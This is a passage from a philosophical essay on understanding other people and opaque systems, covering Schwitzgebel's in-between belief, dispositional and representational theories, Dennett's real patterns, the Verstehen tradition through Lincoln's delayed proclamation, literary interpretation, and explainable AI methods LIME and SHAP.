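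The mindreader is still much better off than the visitor. She can work out what Molly would do if she thought the umbrella was broken, or if she wanted to get wet. By Grimm's standard she has some understanding of Molly, since she can see how changing one thing would change another. She resembles Rosa, who could say what litmus paper would do in various liquids without knowing how acid changes its colour. Butterfill describes the interpreter as also *knowing why*, so a reductionist can accept his distinction and say that the interpreter simply knows more.

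Lewis states his principles in terms of what Karl ought to believe and has good reason to do, so someone who reasoned in those terms would be interpreting in Butterfill's sense. But a computer could follow the same procedure by calculating a score for each scheme and choosing the highest. It needn't understand why beliefs justify actions any more than the map user needs to understand why maps work. That would be enough to produce the list, though perhaps not to know Karl as a person. Suppose Karl leaves his umbrella at home under a black sky. A mindreader can look for another belief that would usually have this effect, such as the belief that the clouds will pass. On Butterfill's account, only an interpreter can also understand that this belief may be false and that Karl may therefore be making a mistake.

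## A woman whose conduct contradicts what she says she believes

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor in the United States who says that all races are equally intelligent. She has studied the research, finds the case for equality compelling and often argues for it with complete sincerity. But when she looks around the classroom on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. If one of them makes an insightful comment, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it, although her black students make such comments just as often. Schwitzgebel adds that she may be well aware of her bias and trying to overcome it.

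Lewis's interpreter had to work out from the physical facts what Karl believed. We already know what Juliet says, does and feels, but it is still hard to say whether she believes the races are equally intelligent. If that question has no yes-or-no answer, an interpreter needs another aim, and understanding her is an obvious candidate.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In 1949 Gilbert Ryle described what it is to believe that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this tells people the ice is thin and objects if they deny it. He also skates warily, shudders and imagines accidents. On a dispositional account, to believe the ice is thin is to be disposed to do things like these.

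Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops this idea with what he calls dispositional stereotypes. The stereotype for a belief is the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. To have the belief is just to match the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects, which depend on the context. He thinks personality traits work the same way. A hot-tempered person gets angry easily and cools off slowly, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than having dispositions like these. Earlier dispositionalists generally hoped to replace talk of minds with something less mysterious, such as talk of behaviour. Schwitzgebel doesn't aim to do this, so his stereotypes include ways of thinking and feeling as well as ways of acting.

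Juliet matches only part of the stereotype for believing that the races are equally intelligent:

| | Dispositions that fit the belief | Dispositions that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | She argues for equality and condemns racist remarks | She grades black students' work and guides class discussion in a biased way |
| Thinking | She concludes from the research that the races are equal | She needs more evidence to judge a black job applicant intelligent, and expects less wit from a black cashier |
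| Feeling | She is sure of equality when she considers the question, and racist remarks shock her | A black student's good essay surprises her more than a white student's |

A mismatch doesn't always count against a belief, because dispositions show only if other things are equal. A man who is stingy with his beer may believe there is some in his fridge but not offer any to a thirsty guest. His stinginess excuses the mismatch, since in most other situations he will still act, think and feel like someone who believes the beer is there. Juliet has no similar excuse, because her bias affects how she teaches, hires and talks to strangers, and she isn't concealing anything.

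### Neither yes nor no

Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing. He compares her to a computer that is almost always stable but tends to crash after printing. It is stable enough for someone who wants to play games on a plane, but not for someone who has to print a dissertation, and the most careful way to describe it is to specify when it crashes. Similarly, if we only want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality, but a black student advising another about her class can fairly say that she doesn't.

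Being in between is different from being unsure. If Juliet had a credence of 0.6 in equality, she would hesitate when the subject came up. Instead, she is confident that people are equal in general, but her reactions to individuals consistently contradict that view.

Other philosophers have given more definite answers about similar cases. Schwitzgebel applies their views to Juliet and objects to each of them.

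| View | What Juliet believes | Schwitzgebel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is what guides a person's reflective responses (Aaron Zimmerman, Tamar Gendler) | That the races are equal | Habits respond to evidence too, and considered judgements often don't |
| People can have beliefs that they themselves reject as false (David Hunter) | That black people are less intelligent | This leaves out what she concludes and defends when she thinks about it |
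| Her confidence changes with the situation (Darrell Rowbottom) | Sometimes one, sometimes the other | This doesn't tell us what she believes while she is mowing the lawn |
| She has contradictory beliefs (Brie Gertler) | Both | This only adds confusion to a description of when she reacts in each way |

He also argues against Rowbottom that Juliet can react in both ways at once. She might undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

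Schwitzgebel admits that his disagreement with Zimmerman and Gendler is partly about how to use the word "belief". He worries that if we equate belief with considered judgement, we will too easily think ourselves free of prejudice once our judgements are right. That is a good reason to adopt his usage. But someone who did equate the two could describe all the same dispositions and still answer "yes, she believes it". Whether the question has a yes-or-no answer therefore depends partly on how we choose to use the word "belief".

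### Explaining Juliet without a verdict

Suppose we learn more about how Juliet's reactions are connected. When she considers a general question about race, she thinks about the research. When she meets a black student, she expects little before the student speaks, so a good comment surprises her, and she needs to hear several before she changes her mind. If this is right, most of the bias in her grading should disappear when she doesn't know who wrote the essays. We can then explain what she does, and say how it would change, without deciding whether she believes the races are equally intelligent.

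On Schwitzgebel's view, there is no yes-or-no fact about whether Juliet has this belief. If interpretation aimed to know whether she has it, it would therefore fail. Yet our account of her dispositions seems to succeed. Someone might conclude that interpretation aims at understanding rather than knowledge.

A reductionist can reply that the account consists of more knowledge. We know that Juliet expects less of black students, and that the grades she gives depend on this expectation. We may even know that she neither quite believes nor quite fails to believe in equality. Schwitzgebel's own description of a similar case supports this reply. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel says that we could know everything there is to know about her and still be unable to classify her as believing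 it or not, because once we know her dispositions there is no further fact to discover. The reply is decisive against the argument as stated, because although an interpreter of Juliet may be wrong to look for a yes or a no, what they should look for instead could still be something to know.

Another of Schwitzgebel's remarks is more useful to anti-reductionists. Nobody can list all the dispositions that belong to a belief, and he thinks a practised, intuitive grasp of the subject is a better guide than any set of rules to which mismatches have an excuse. Suppose Juliet says nothing when a dinner guest makes a racist joke. She may not have heard it, she may have been too shocked to speak, or it may not have struck her as very bad. Someone who had memorised a hundred of her dispositions might have no idea which explanation to prefer, whereas a close friend might see at once that silence is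 unlike her. Unlike the boy who repeated "faulty wiring", the friend can deal with new cases. Grimm would count that ability as knowledge, so it doesn't refute reductionism, but it is more than a longer list of truths about Juliet.

### Opium's power to send people to sleep

In *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), Molière mocks a candidate for a medical degree who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power, meaning a power to put people to sleep. Dispositional accounts of belief seem open to the same ridicule. If thinking black students less able just consists in being disposed to give them lower grades, and so on, then saying that Juliet partly thinks this hardly explains the grades she gives.

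The candidate's answer isn't completely empty, since it implies that the patient fell asleep because of the opium and not because it was late. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief*, similarly points out that people say a glass broke "because it was fragile". They imply that a sturdier glass would have survived the same knock. But such explanations tell us very little unless we can relate the disposition to something else:

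- *The conditions under which it shows itself.* If Juliet's grading is biased only when she knows who wrote an essay, we know how to prevent the bias.
- *Other dispositions.* Her grades, her surprise and her hiring decisions may all depend on the same low expectations. In that case, seeing one of them gives us reason to predict the others.
- *Whatever produces it.* Opium contains morphine, which acts on receptors in the brain. Something in Juliet must likewise produce her dispositions.

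Either of the first two relations is enough to escape Molière's joke, because neither follows merely from the statement that Juliet is disposed to give black students lower grades. The third raises a more serious problem for dispositionalists. Their main opponents are representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it that plays a certain role in one's thinking. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, call dispositionalism a superficial account of belief and representationalism a deep one. A superficial account identifies a belief with a pattern in what a person does and experiences, while a deep account identifies it with something that causes the pattern.

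Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that only a deep account can explain how beliefs cause behaviour. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass; something has to hit it. In the same way, they think, a disposition to behave causes nothing without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that whatever underlies the disposition does the causing. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see no prospect of matching each belief with a type of brain state, and if what underlies the disposition is a mental representation, then the representationalist was right.

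Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support this with a card-sorting experiment. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that aren't diamonds and aren't hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference, because the second group's representation of the task contains negations, which take extra effort to process. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly and make more mistakes, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where that disposition comes from, since citing it seems only to redescribe the behavior.

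They explain Juliet by supposing that she stores her beliefs in separate fragments. One contains the belief that the races are equal, and she draws on it in speech and conscious planning. Another contains a racist belief, which influences her less deliberate behaviour. On this view, saying that she believes both things isn't confusing, because it tells us something about how her mind is organised.

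The card experiment shows that a list of dispositions can leave out something important. The explanation of Juliet is less convincing, since it doesn't say why she uses one fragment when she speaks and the other when she grades. Unless we have independent evidence of the fragments, "a stored racist belief influences her grading" adds little to "she is disposed to grade in a racist way". Representationalists can look for such evidence. For example, if people have stored the belief that there are eight planets but must infer that there are fewer than 127, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect them to make the first judgment faster.

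Schwitzgebel doesn't object to research of this kind, but he denies that we would learn from it what belief is. He says we would naturally credit an alien with a belief if it acted, thought and felt exactly as we do when we hold that belief, however different its inner workings were. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that a dispositional explanation, such as knowing that someone is conscientious, can give us a richer understanding of why that person has no credit card debt, though they don't think it describes the mechanism. Someone interpreting Juliet may not need to know the mechanism unless they aim to change her.

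### A pattern under noise

Daniel Dennett thought that beliefs could be real without being separate items in the head. Suppose you want to predict a chess computer's next move. You could calculate what its circuits will do (the physical stance) or work from what its program is designed to do (the design stance). It is usually far easier to treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules, and to look for the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and thought we take it towards one another all the time.

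Curry (2020) explains in *Interpretivism and norms* that Dennett thinks what someone believes depends on which interpretation yields the most predictions and the most useful ones. Davidson instead prefers the most charitable interpretation.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that these predictions work because they pick out patterns that really exist in behaviour. His example is a set of pictures printed by a computer program, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program alternates ten black dots with ten white ones in every row, which makes five black squares, and then changes some of the dots at random. It changes 1% of the dots in the clearest picture and half of them in the noisiest, where no squares are visible.

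For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the picture is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. The full list takes 900 binary digits, one for each dot. For the clearest picture, we could describe the squares in a few words and then give the positions of the nine wrong dots. Each position takes ten binary digits, so the nine positions take only 90. If a tenth of the dots were wrong, listing their positions would take 900 digits, as many as the full list, though a more efficient code could reduce this to about 420. When half the dots are wrong, no code can be expected to save anything.

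An attribution of belief is also a short description that allows for exceptions. If we say "Juliet thinks black students are less able", we cover many of her reactions but treat her arguments for equality as noise. Those arguments aren't random, though, and a slightly longer description, "Juliet argues for equality in general and expects less of black individuals", covers them too. A belief is in-between when the usual short description misses a pattern that a longer one would include.

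Dennett allows that two ways of attributing beliefs might predict someone's behaviour equally well in the long run and still differ on crucial cases. He thinks no deeper fact would then determine which one gave the person's real beliefs. Lewis would have concluded that we were missing a constraint.

### The priest, the deacon and the peach

Curry imagines a Catholic parishioner who says in Bible study that she is unsure about the resurrection, but who goes to Mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The deacon says she disbelieves in the resurrection, and the priest says she believes in it. They agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. For Davidson, at least one of them must be mistaken. For Dennett, who is right depends on who would better predict her behaviour over the years.

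Curry thinks the priest and the deacon may both be right. He treats folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, as a kind of modelling. When we attribute a belief, we use a model of how someone would tend to act, think and feel if they took the world to be a certain way. Having the belief means living in a way that fits the model. The priest's model gives more weight to taking part in church life, and the deacon's to accepting what the church teaches. The parishioner therefore believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model and disbelieves in it relative to the deacon's.

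The philosopher Krzysztof Poslajko objects that Curry hasn't explained how interpretation could make something a belief, or whether there could be beliefs without interpreters. He thinks Curry would do better to keep the dispositions and drop the claim about interpreters, since neither Ryle's nor Schwitzgebel's view requires it.

Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, replies that there could be no beliefs without interpreters. A person has countless dispositions, and a dispositionalist has to say which of them make up a given belief. Schwitzgebel uses stereotypes to do this, and Curry points out that a stereotype is a kind of interpretive model. A dispositionalist could instead say that the dispositions belong together because a single inner state produces them, but then believing would consist in being in that state, and the account would no longer be superficial.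 Curry compares beliefs to nutrients. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing could digest it, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients.

Curry is right that dispositionalists need some way of grouping dispositions, and Poslajko's simpler view doesn't clearly provide one. But the peach is a weak example. On an island with no animals, a peach would still nourish anybody who arrived and ate it, so it seems natural to call it nutritious. Similarly, someone's dispositions might fit a model that nobody had ever used. Our interests may explain why we group dispositions as we do, even if beliefs don't depend on our existence. Curry says that people would have the same dispositions without interpreters, so the dispute makes little difference to explaining what Juliet does.

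### Useful attributions that aren't accurate

If attributions are models, they can be useful without being accurate. Suppose a student decides that Juliet is a committed racist who only pretends to believe in equality. The student will correctly predict both the grades she gives and the speeches she makes. But a committed racist would probably resist anonymous grading, and wouldn't mind learning that she had been giving black students lower grades than they deserved. Juliet would probably be dismayed to learn this and welcome anonymous grading. The student can predict much of what Juliet does and still misunderstand her, because they are wrong about what her behaviour depends on.

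Like the false assumptions about gases, an inaccurate attribution is harmless if a more accurate one would lead to the same conclusions about what depends on what. If Schwitzgebel is right, "She thinks black students are less able" isn't quite true of Juliet, but it is harmless to a student choosing a class, who only needs to know that Juliet will probably underrate some people in it. It would mislead a colleague deciding whether to tell Juliet about her grading, because it suggests that she would defend her grades.

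Schwitzgebel discusses a nursing robot that goes to the second drawer for some pills after someone has secretly moved them. It is natural to say the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer. He regards conscious experience as an important part of belief, so he would count a robot without it as at best an in-between believer. He suggests writing "belief*" for a state that involves the right behaviour, with or without experience. A nurse who leaves out the asterisk can still correctly understand that the robot went to that drawer because it had left the pills there, and that it would have gone elsewhere if it had detected the move. She would be misled only if she also expected the robot to feel surprised when it found the drawer empty.

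## Understanding Abraham Lincoln from the inside and from the outside

In July 1862 Abraham Lincoln told his cabinet that he meant to free the slaves in the rebel states. He waited to announce it until the Union army had turned back a Confederate invasion at Antietam two months later. His secretary of state had persuaded him that a proclamation during a run of defeats would look desperate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical psychologist who has accurately charted how Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another. From her chart she can work out that an earlier victory would have led to an earlier proclamation. According to a long tradition, the entry says, she would still lack an important sort of understanding, because she wouldn't understand what it was like to be Lincoln or to regard the world as he did. If the tradition is right, understanding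 a person requires something that isn't needed to understand a physical thing such as a gas.

The case is hard to judge because the psychologist is human. She has been afraid and made promises, and she can hardly avoid drawing on those experiences when she reads her own chart. In *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue*, Grimm offers a cleaner case, in which a traveller from a remote corner of the universe studies a man until it grasps how his beliefs, desires and actions depend on one another. Grimm can easily imagine the man complaining that the traveller doesn't "really" understand him.

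### Verstehen and re-enactment

Philosophers often call this the *Verstehen* tradition, after the German word for understanding. Early in the eighteenth century, Giambattista Vico argued that we can have special insight into what other people have made or done, because imagination lets us enter their minds. Johann Gottfried Herder later spoke of feeling one's way into a foreign culture, though he thought this often required slow historical and linguistic research.

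Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) developed the idea into a theory of the human sciences, such as history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*, he held that the natural sciences chiefly seek to explain things by laws, while the human sciences seek to understand human life. They study lived experience, including what people feel and want as well as what they believe. As one scholar summarises him, Dilthey thought we understand an episode in someone's life only when we see how it helps realise their basic values. To understand Lincoln's delay, then, we would have to see what the Union meant to him.

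According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dilthey had concluded by 1900 that people don't fully understand even their own experience through introspection, and must also interpret how they express it in words and actions. A historian who wants to know about Lincoln's inner life therefore has to start with his letters and speeches.

The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) was more concerned with thought. He held that historians can chart a person's thoughts from outside, as a psychologist does, or *re-enact* them by thinking them through again for themselves. To re-enact Lincoln's delay, a historian might reason that the army keeps losing, that a proclamation now would look like a cry for help, that a victory would change this, and so that it is better to wait. She then sees these considerations as reasons to wait, whereas a chart would show only that they led Lincoln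 to do so.

### Saucers of mud

Grimm is more specific about what the outside view omits. He imagines someone devoted to collecting saucers of mud. We might learn how the collector's beliefs and desires fit together, and even simulate them well enough to predict what he will do next, but still find the project perplexing. Grimm thinks this is because we can't see anything worth wanting in a saucer of mud. On his view, understanding a person involves both grasping the structure of their mind and seeing their ends as desirable or choiceworthy, and the second seems to require a different mental attitude from the first.

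We easily overlook this second element when someone's goals are familiar. Grimm, in *Why Study History?*, argues that historians and scientists seek much the same kind of understanding, because both want to know what depends on what. On his account, Alexander the Great invaded India because he wanted to reach the ends of the world and believed the invasion would get him there. This explanation satisfies most of us because we can see the appeal of that goal. Someone who couldn't might find Alexander as puzzling as the mud collector.

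Morales-Carbonell (2021), in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, doubts that the second element is separate. Calling an end desirable can't just mean that somebody could desire it, since somebody could desire almost anything. Morales-Carbonell takes Grimm to mean that *we* could desire it. But we find out what we could desire in much the same way as what anybody could. For instance, we may judge that Sven could want chocolate because he has eaten it before, because his sister likes it and has similar tastes, or because we can imagine him wanting it. Whether he does want it depends on things like whether he can get it and whether it has ever given him a stomach ache. When we see this, we grasp how a desire depends on a person's situation and history, and that means grasping structure.

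Morales-Carbonell allows one exception. When we imagine ourselves in someone's position, we may find ourselves wanting what they want. We haven't reasoned our way to this desire, and it doesn't lead us to act, because we are only imagining. Morales-Carbonell thinks such desires are valuable, but is not convinced we need them to understand other people.

This criticism works against the claim that we need a special attitude to discover *whether* we could want something. It does less to explain how we might stop being puzzled. I could know that I would want saucers of mud if I had grown up among people who prized them, and still see no point in having any. But if the collector tells me that each saucer holds mud from a village that a flood destroyed, I learn a reason for keeping them and can see why he does, though I may have no wish to start a collection.

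O'Brien, in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, focuses on reasons, and suggests that Grimm's condition may be too strong. She imagines three people, whom we can call Ada, Ben and Carla, who wonder why Al Gore conceded the 2000 presidential election when this would put a Republican in the White House. They all hear that Gore wanted to avoid the unrest that a longer dispute might cause. Ada decides that he was right. Ben would have preferred him to hold out for longer, but he sees the force of Gore's reason and thinks it was permissible to concede. Carla can't see why avoiding unrest should matter more than stopping a Republican presidency. O'Brien says that Ada and Ben, but not Carla, understand the concession as a rational response to Gore's situation. Carla may go on to investigate why Gore worried so much about unrest.

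O'Brien's own condition, that we must judge an action at least permissible, also seems too strong. Grimm quotes the classicist Mary Beard, who says that we must get into the mindset of the Romans who bought slaves at Ephesus if we want "to understand rather than just deplore" what they did. She guesses that they thought they were doing their shopping. Perhaps they wanted a tutor for a child and worried about being cheated. Buying a slave was neither justified nor permissible, so O'Brien would have to say that we can't understand it in her sense. Yet Beard seems to help us understand the buyers. We can see why a tutor was attractive, and we learn that the buyers took slavery so much for granted that they hardly considered what counted against it. O'Brien might call this merely psychological understanding, but it still involves seeing a reason as a reason. To understand an action in this way,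 we need to see what counted in its favour, but we needn't agree that it was enough.

### What the psychologist might lack

If something is missing from the psychologist's understanding of Lincoln, it could be further facts, a better command of certain concepts, or an ability to see reasons as reasons.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that some facts are accessible only from a first-person point of view. If there are such facts about what it was like to be Lincoln, then learning them would give us knowledge, and the psychologist has simply left them off her chart. But experience may not teach us facts. In a well-known thought experiment, Mary knows all the science of colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, suggests that when Mary first sees a red rose, she understands its redness in a new way even if she gains no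 new propositional knowledge. That would be a problem for a reductionist who thinks all understanding consists in knowing truths.

Grimm distinguishes knowing how an experience feels, such as the taste of vanilla, from knowing what it is like to have someone's cares and worries. He thinks the second is more important for understanding people. Knowing how an experience feels matters less for explaining Lincoln's delay. Lincoln's son Willie had died that February, and someone who has lost a child may understand Lincoln's grief better than the psychologist does, but not why he waited for a victory.

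The problem might instead be her concepts. The social theorist Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what "love" is. The daughter can use the word, but without the relevant experience she will often apply it wrongly. Peter Winch argued that people can't acquire another culture's concepts one at a time. To know what a medieval knight means by praying, for example, we may need to know how he connects it with honour, duty and salvation.

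Similarly, a psychologist with a poor grasp of what an oath of office meant to Lincoln might write "He felt bound by his oath" and then be wrong about what else he would do. But then her chart would contain mistakes, and we supposed it was accurate. Mastering a concept isn't the same as accepting another truth, but people need that mastery to know truths that involve the concept. So someone who already has all the relevant knowledge is unlikely to lack mastery of the concepts involved.

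The ability to see reasons as reasons is a better candidate. Karsten Stueber, whom Morales-Carbonell quotes, argues that we have to re-enact someone's considerations with our own practical abilities to understand how they could be that person's reasons. A computer could apply Lewis's principles without this ability. Grimm's traveller might likewise know that Lincoln's fear of looking desperate led him to wait, but have no idea why it was a reason to wait.

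We could tell the traveller that it was a good reason, and the traveller might come to know this by taking our word for it. The traveller would then be like the Tortoise, who accepts that a conclusion follows but can't see that it does. If knowledge consists only in accepting truths on good grounds, seeing the reason is something more than knowledge. Grimm would still call it knowledge. He compares knowledge to a house with many rooms, which has space for perception, insight into necessary truths, and any other mental power that gets things right reliably and not by accident. Seeing what supports what could have a room there too, provided that people can be right or wrong about it. O'Brien thinks they can. For her, a reason is usually a state of affairs, such as the rain that favours taking an umbrella. She holds that a reader who misjudges how weighty the reasons were doesn't fully understand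 the action.

On this view, the traveller can't see how a consideration supports a decision, much as the boy couldn't see how faulty wiring would cause a fire.

### Projection, hidden causes and the interpreter's own standpoint

In the mid-twentieth century, positivists such as Theodore Abel objected that it is easy to project one's own concerns onto other people. They added that reliving someone else's experience in imagination doesn't explain it, since people often live through events without understanding them.

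Grimm, following the philosopher of history Louis Mink, separates empathy as a method from understanding as a goal. This helps with projection, because a historian can guess at Lincoln's reasoning by re-enacting it and then check the guess against his cabinet members' diaries. The point about reliving is good if reliving means having the same feelings again, but it is weaker against Collingwood, since someone who rethinks an argument learns what it supports. Still, even a perfect re-enactment can't show that these were Lincoln's actual reasons. The historian also needs the kind of evidence that went into the psychologist's chart.

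Critical theorists, who study how power shapes what people think, object that a person's own perspective often hides the real causes of what they do, such as motives they don't acknowledge or economic conditions that limit their choices. For example, anyone who took up the point of view of Juliet, the professor whose grading was biased, while she marked essays might see only some good essays and some weaker ones. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas replies that we need to move back and forth between the person's perspective and the structures around them. That seems right, since a critic who thinks Juliet's reasons conceal a prejudice still has to know what she took her reasons to be.

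Hans-Georg Gadamer raised a different difficulty in 1960. He thought we can never leave our own concerns behind and adopt someone else's, because we always take our own framework with us. In his view, we understand other people by bringing their outlook together with ours, and this may change our own concepts. Someone who studies the knight's prayers, for instance, may end up with a broader idea of what prayer is.

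A modern reader of Lincoln's letters can't forget that the Union won the war. She can set that knowledge aside when she thinks through his choices in 1862, but only because she is aware of it. Grimm agrees that other assumptions are much harder to set aside. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel called them "for granteds", and they are so familiar that people scarcely notice them. Grimm answers that understanding comes in degrees, so we can partly succeed. Gadamer would probably say that setting aside our own outlook is the wrong ideal, since we need it to understand anything. But his view doesn't rule out knowledge of other people. A reader with a broader idea of prayer may come to know what the knight was doing without thinking as a knight would.

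### Why Raskolnikov asks for the story of Lazarus

In Dostoyevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov murders two women and later asks Sonia to read him the gospel story of Lazarus, whom Jesus raises from the dead. *The Epistemology of Textual Interpretation* (Bisschop, 2021) gives his reason for asking as an example of what interpreters of texts try to find out.

One answer is that Dostoyevsky meant the scene to prepare us for Raskolnikov's return to life. A student can learn this from a footnote without knowing how the scene does it. A more attentive reader notices that Sonia got her copy of the New Testament from Lizaveta, one of the women Raskolnikov killed, and that the same copy is under his pillow on the last page, when his new life is about to begin. This reader can explain what the novel would lose if Raskolnikov had asked Sonia to read about the feeding of the five thousand instead.

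She uses the ending to understand the scene and the scene to understand the ending. This is the older form of the hermeneutic circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics* explains that we need to understand the whole of a text to understand its parts properly, and the parts to understand the whole. The reader can still make progress by starting with a rough idea of the whole and revising it as she reads.

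An interpretation can fit the parts of a text together and still be wrong about what the author meant. Someone might read Dostoyevsky's 1866 novel as an allegory of the 1917 revolution, but he couldn't have meant that, however well the details matched. Bisschop counts both knowledge and understanding among the aims of interpreting a text, and distinguishes them from applying the text, as when a guilty reader takes comfort from the scene. Gadamer thought application was part of interpretation.

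The two aims that Bisschop accepts usually support each other, since the way the parts fit together is often our best evidence of what the author meant. But a reader can achieve one without the other. If someone found a letter in which Dostoyevsky explained the Lazarus scene, the student could learn exactly what Dostoyevsky had meant, but would still have to go back to the novel to see how the scene, the borrowed book and the ending work together.

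## Explaining a prediction with a simpler model

An automatic procedure sets the weights of a neural network, so nobody meant anything by them in the way Dostoyevsky meant something by a scene. Suppose Nadia, a hospital doctor, sees that a computer model has given a patient a score of 2 for his risk of internal bleeding, when most patients get 0. The model is opaque, meaning that not even its developers can follow how it arrives at its scores. Beside the score is a list of the entries in his record that contributed most to it. Researchers call this list a post-hoc explanation because a separate program drew it up after the model had produced the score.

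Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops such programs. Two of its best-known methods are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) lists medical records, kidney disease and bloodstream infections among the areas where people have used them.

### A simple equation for one patient

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It imitates the opaque model with a much simpler one, which only has to be accurate for cases like the one in question. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes the procedure. For Nadia's patient it would go roughly like this:

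1. Make many copies of his record and change some of the entries in each.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and note the scores.
3. Fit a linear equation to these scores, in which each entry has a fixed weight. Copies that closely resemble the original record count for more.
4. Report the entries with the largest weights.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model does. Here that means the equation and the opaque model should give similar scores for records like this patient's.

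Even a rough imitation can be informative. The paper that introduced LIME describes a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, and LIME revealed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. But it can be hard to say what a highlighted feature means. Longo and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies a 20-year-old as a young adult, with an explanation that highlights the teeth. The system may have relied on the whiteness of the teeth or on the person's smile.

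To see what LIME would tell Nadia, suppose that the score depends only on the patient's doses of a blood thinner, x1, and a painkiller, x2. A dose of 1 is what he takes now and 0 is none. The opaque model might be either of these:

f = x1 + x2

g = 2·x1·x2

In model f, each drug raises the score by itself, while in model g the drugs raise it only when taken together. The patient takes both drugs, so his input is (1,1) and both models give 2.

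If Nadia cuts one dose by a tenth, f falls to 1.9 and g falls to 1.8. LIME, using only small changes like these, would give each drug a weight of 1 for f and 2 for g. Its equation for g would be 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2. This is accurate near the current doses, but it gives a score of −2 to a patient on neither drug, whereas g gives 0.

### Dividing the credit

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes them as assigning "payouts" to "players" according to what each contributed to the total. Here the players are the two drugs, and the total is the difference between this patient's score and a baseline, the score of someone who takes neither drug.

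To calculate the payouts, we start from the baseline and add the drugs one at a time, noting how much each changes the score. The answer can depend on which drug we add first, so we average over both orders. If v is the model's score, the credit for the blood thinner is

½[v(1,0) − v(0,0)] + ½[v(1,1) − v(0,1)].

For f this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 1) = 1, and for g it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 1. The painkiller's credit works out the same way:

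| | f: blood thinner, painkiller | g: blood thinner, painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Credit if we add the blood thinner first | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Credit if we add the painkiller first | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Shapley values (the average) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Score if the patient stops one drug | 1 | 0 |

With ten inputs there are more than three million possible orders, so programs usually estimate the values.

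Both models have the same Shapley values, but removing a drug affects them differently. If Nadia deletes the painkiller from the record, f falls to 1 and g falls to 0. She could know the exact Shapley values, and even how the program calculated them, without being able to tell which of these will happen. Her explanation is true and exact, but she doesn't understand how the score depends on the two drugs together.

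Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining understanding in explainable AI by what people can do. By that standard Nadia understands the score poorly, just as the boy understood the fire poorly when he could only repeat "faulty wiring". A reductionist can reply that she is missing a short fact, namely that the score is 0 if the patient takes only one drug. This is a good reply, because almost anyone could use that fact. The example shows that knowing the credits isn't enough for understanding, but it doesn't settle whether knowing something else would be.

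### Whether the explanation has to be true

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the field should aim at understanding rather than explanation. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for a particular decision by a deep neural network, because even someone who examined all its weights couldn't trace the decision to specific causal paths. In his view, the standard for understanding is less strict. A subway map changes the distances between stations to make the network easier to follow, though it must still show the right stations and connections. A simple model of an opaque one can likewise be false in some respects, provided it fits the original well enough, is comprehensible to its users and makes its limits clear.

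He also thinks the right explanation depends on the audience. An explanation that suits a model's developers may be useless to a parole officer who uses its predictions, because she won't become a computer scientist.

But Páez thinks an explanation must do more than seem clear to the user. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming, for instance, can't say how an eruption as large as Krakatoa's would affect temperatures. That takes some understanding of the atmosphere as a system, and Páez concludes that understanding one decision takes some understanding of the model that made it. He finds methods that only let users change the inputs and watch the outputs inadequate. Users who rely on them treat the model as an oracle, he says, since they can generalise from a few trials but can't reason from knowledge of how the model works.

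Nadia's example supports Páez's choice of aim, since she had a true explanation and still couldn't say what would happen if the patient stopped one drug. It gives less support to his view of truth. LIME's equation is false of g as a whole, but Nadia can correctly infer from it that cutting either dose by a tenth would lower the score by about 0.2. So a partly false equation can help her understand the model, as point molecules helped with understanding a gas. Páez wants such models to be as faithful as possible and their limits to be stated openly, and both conditions help prevent users from believing the false parts.

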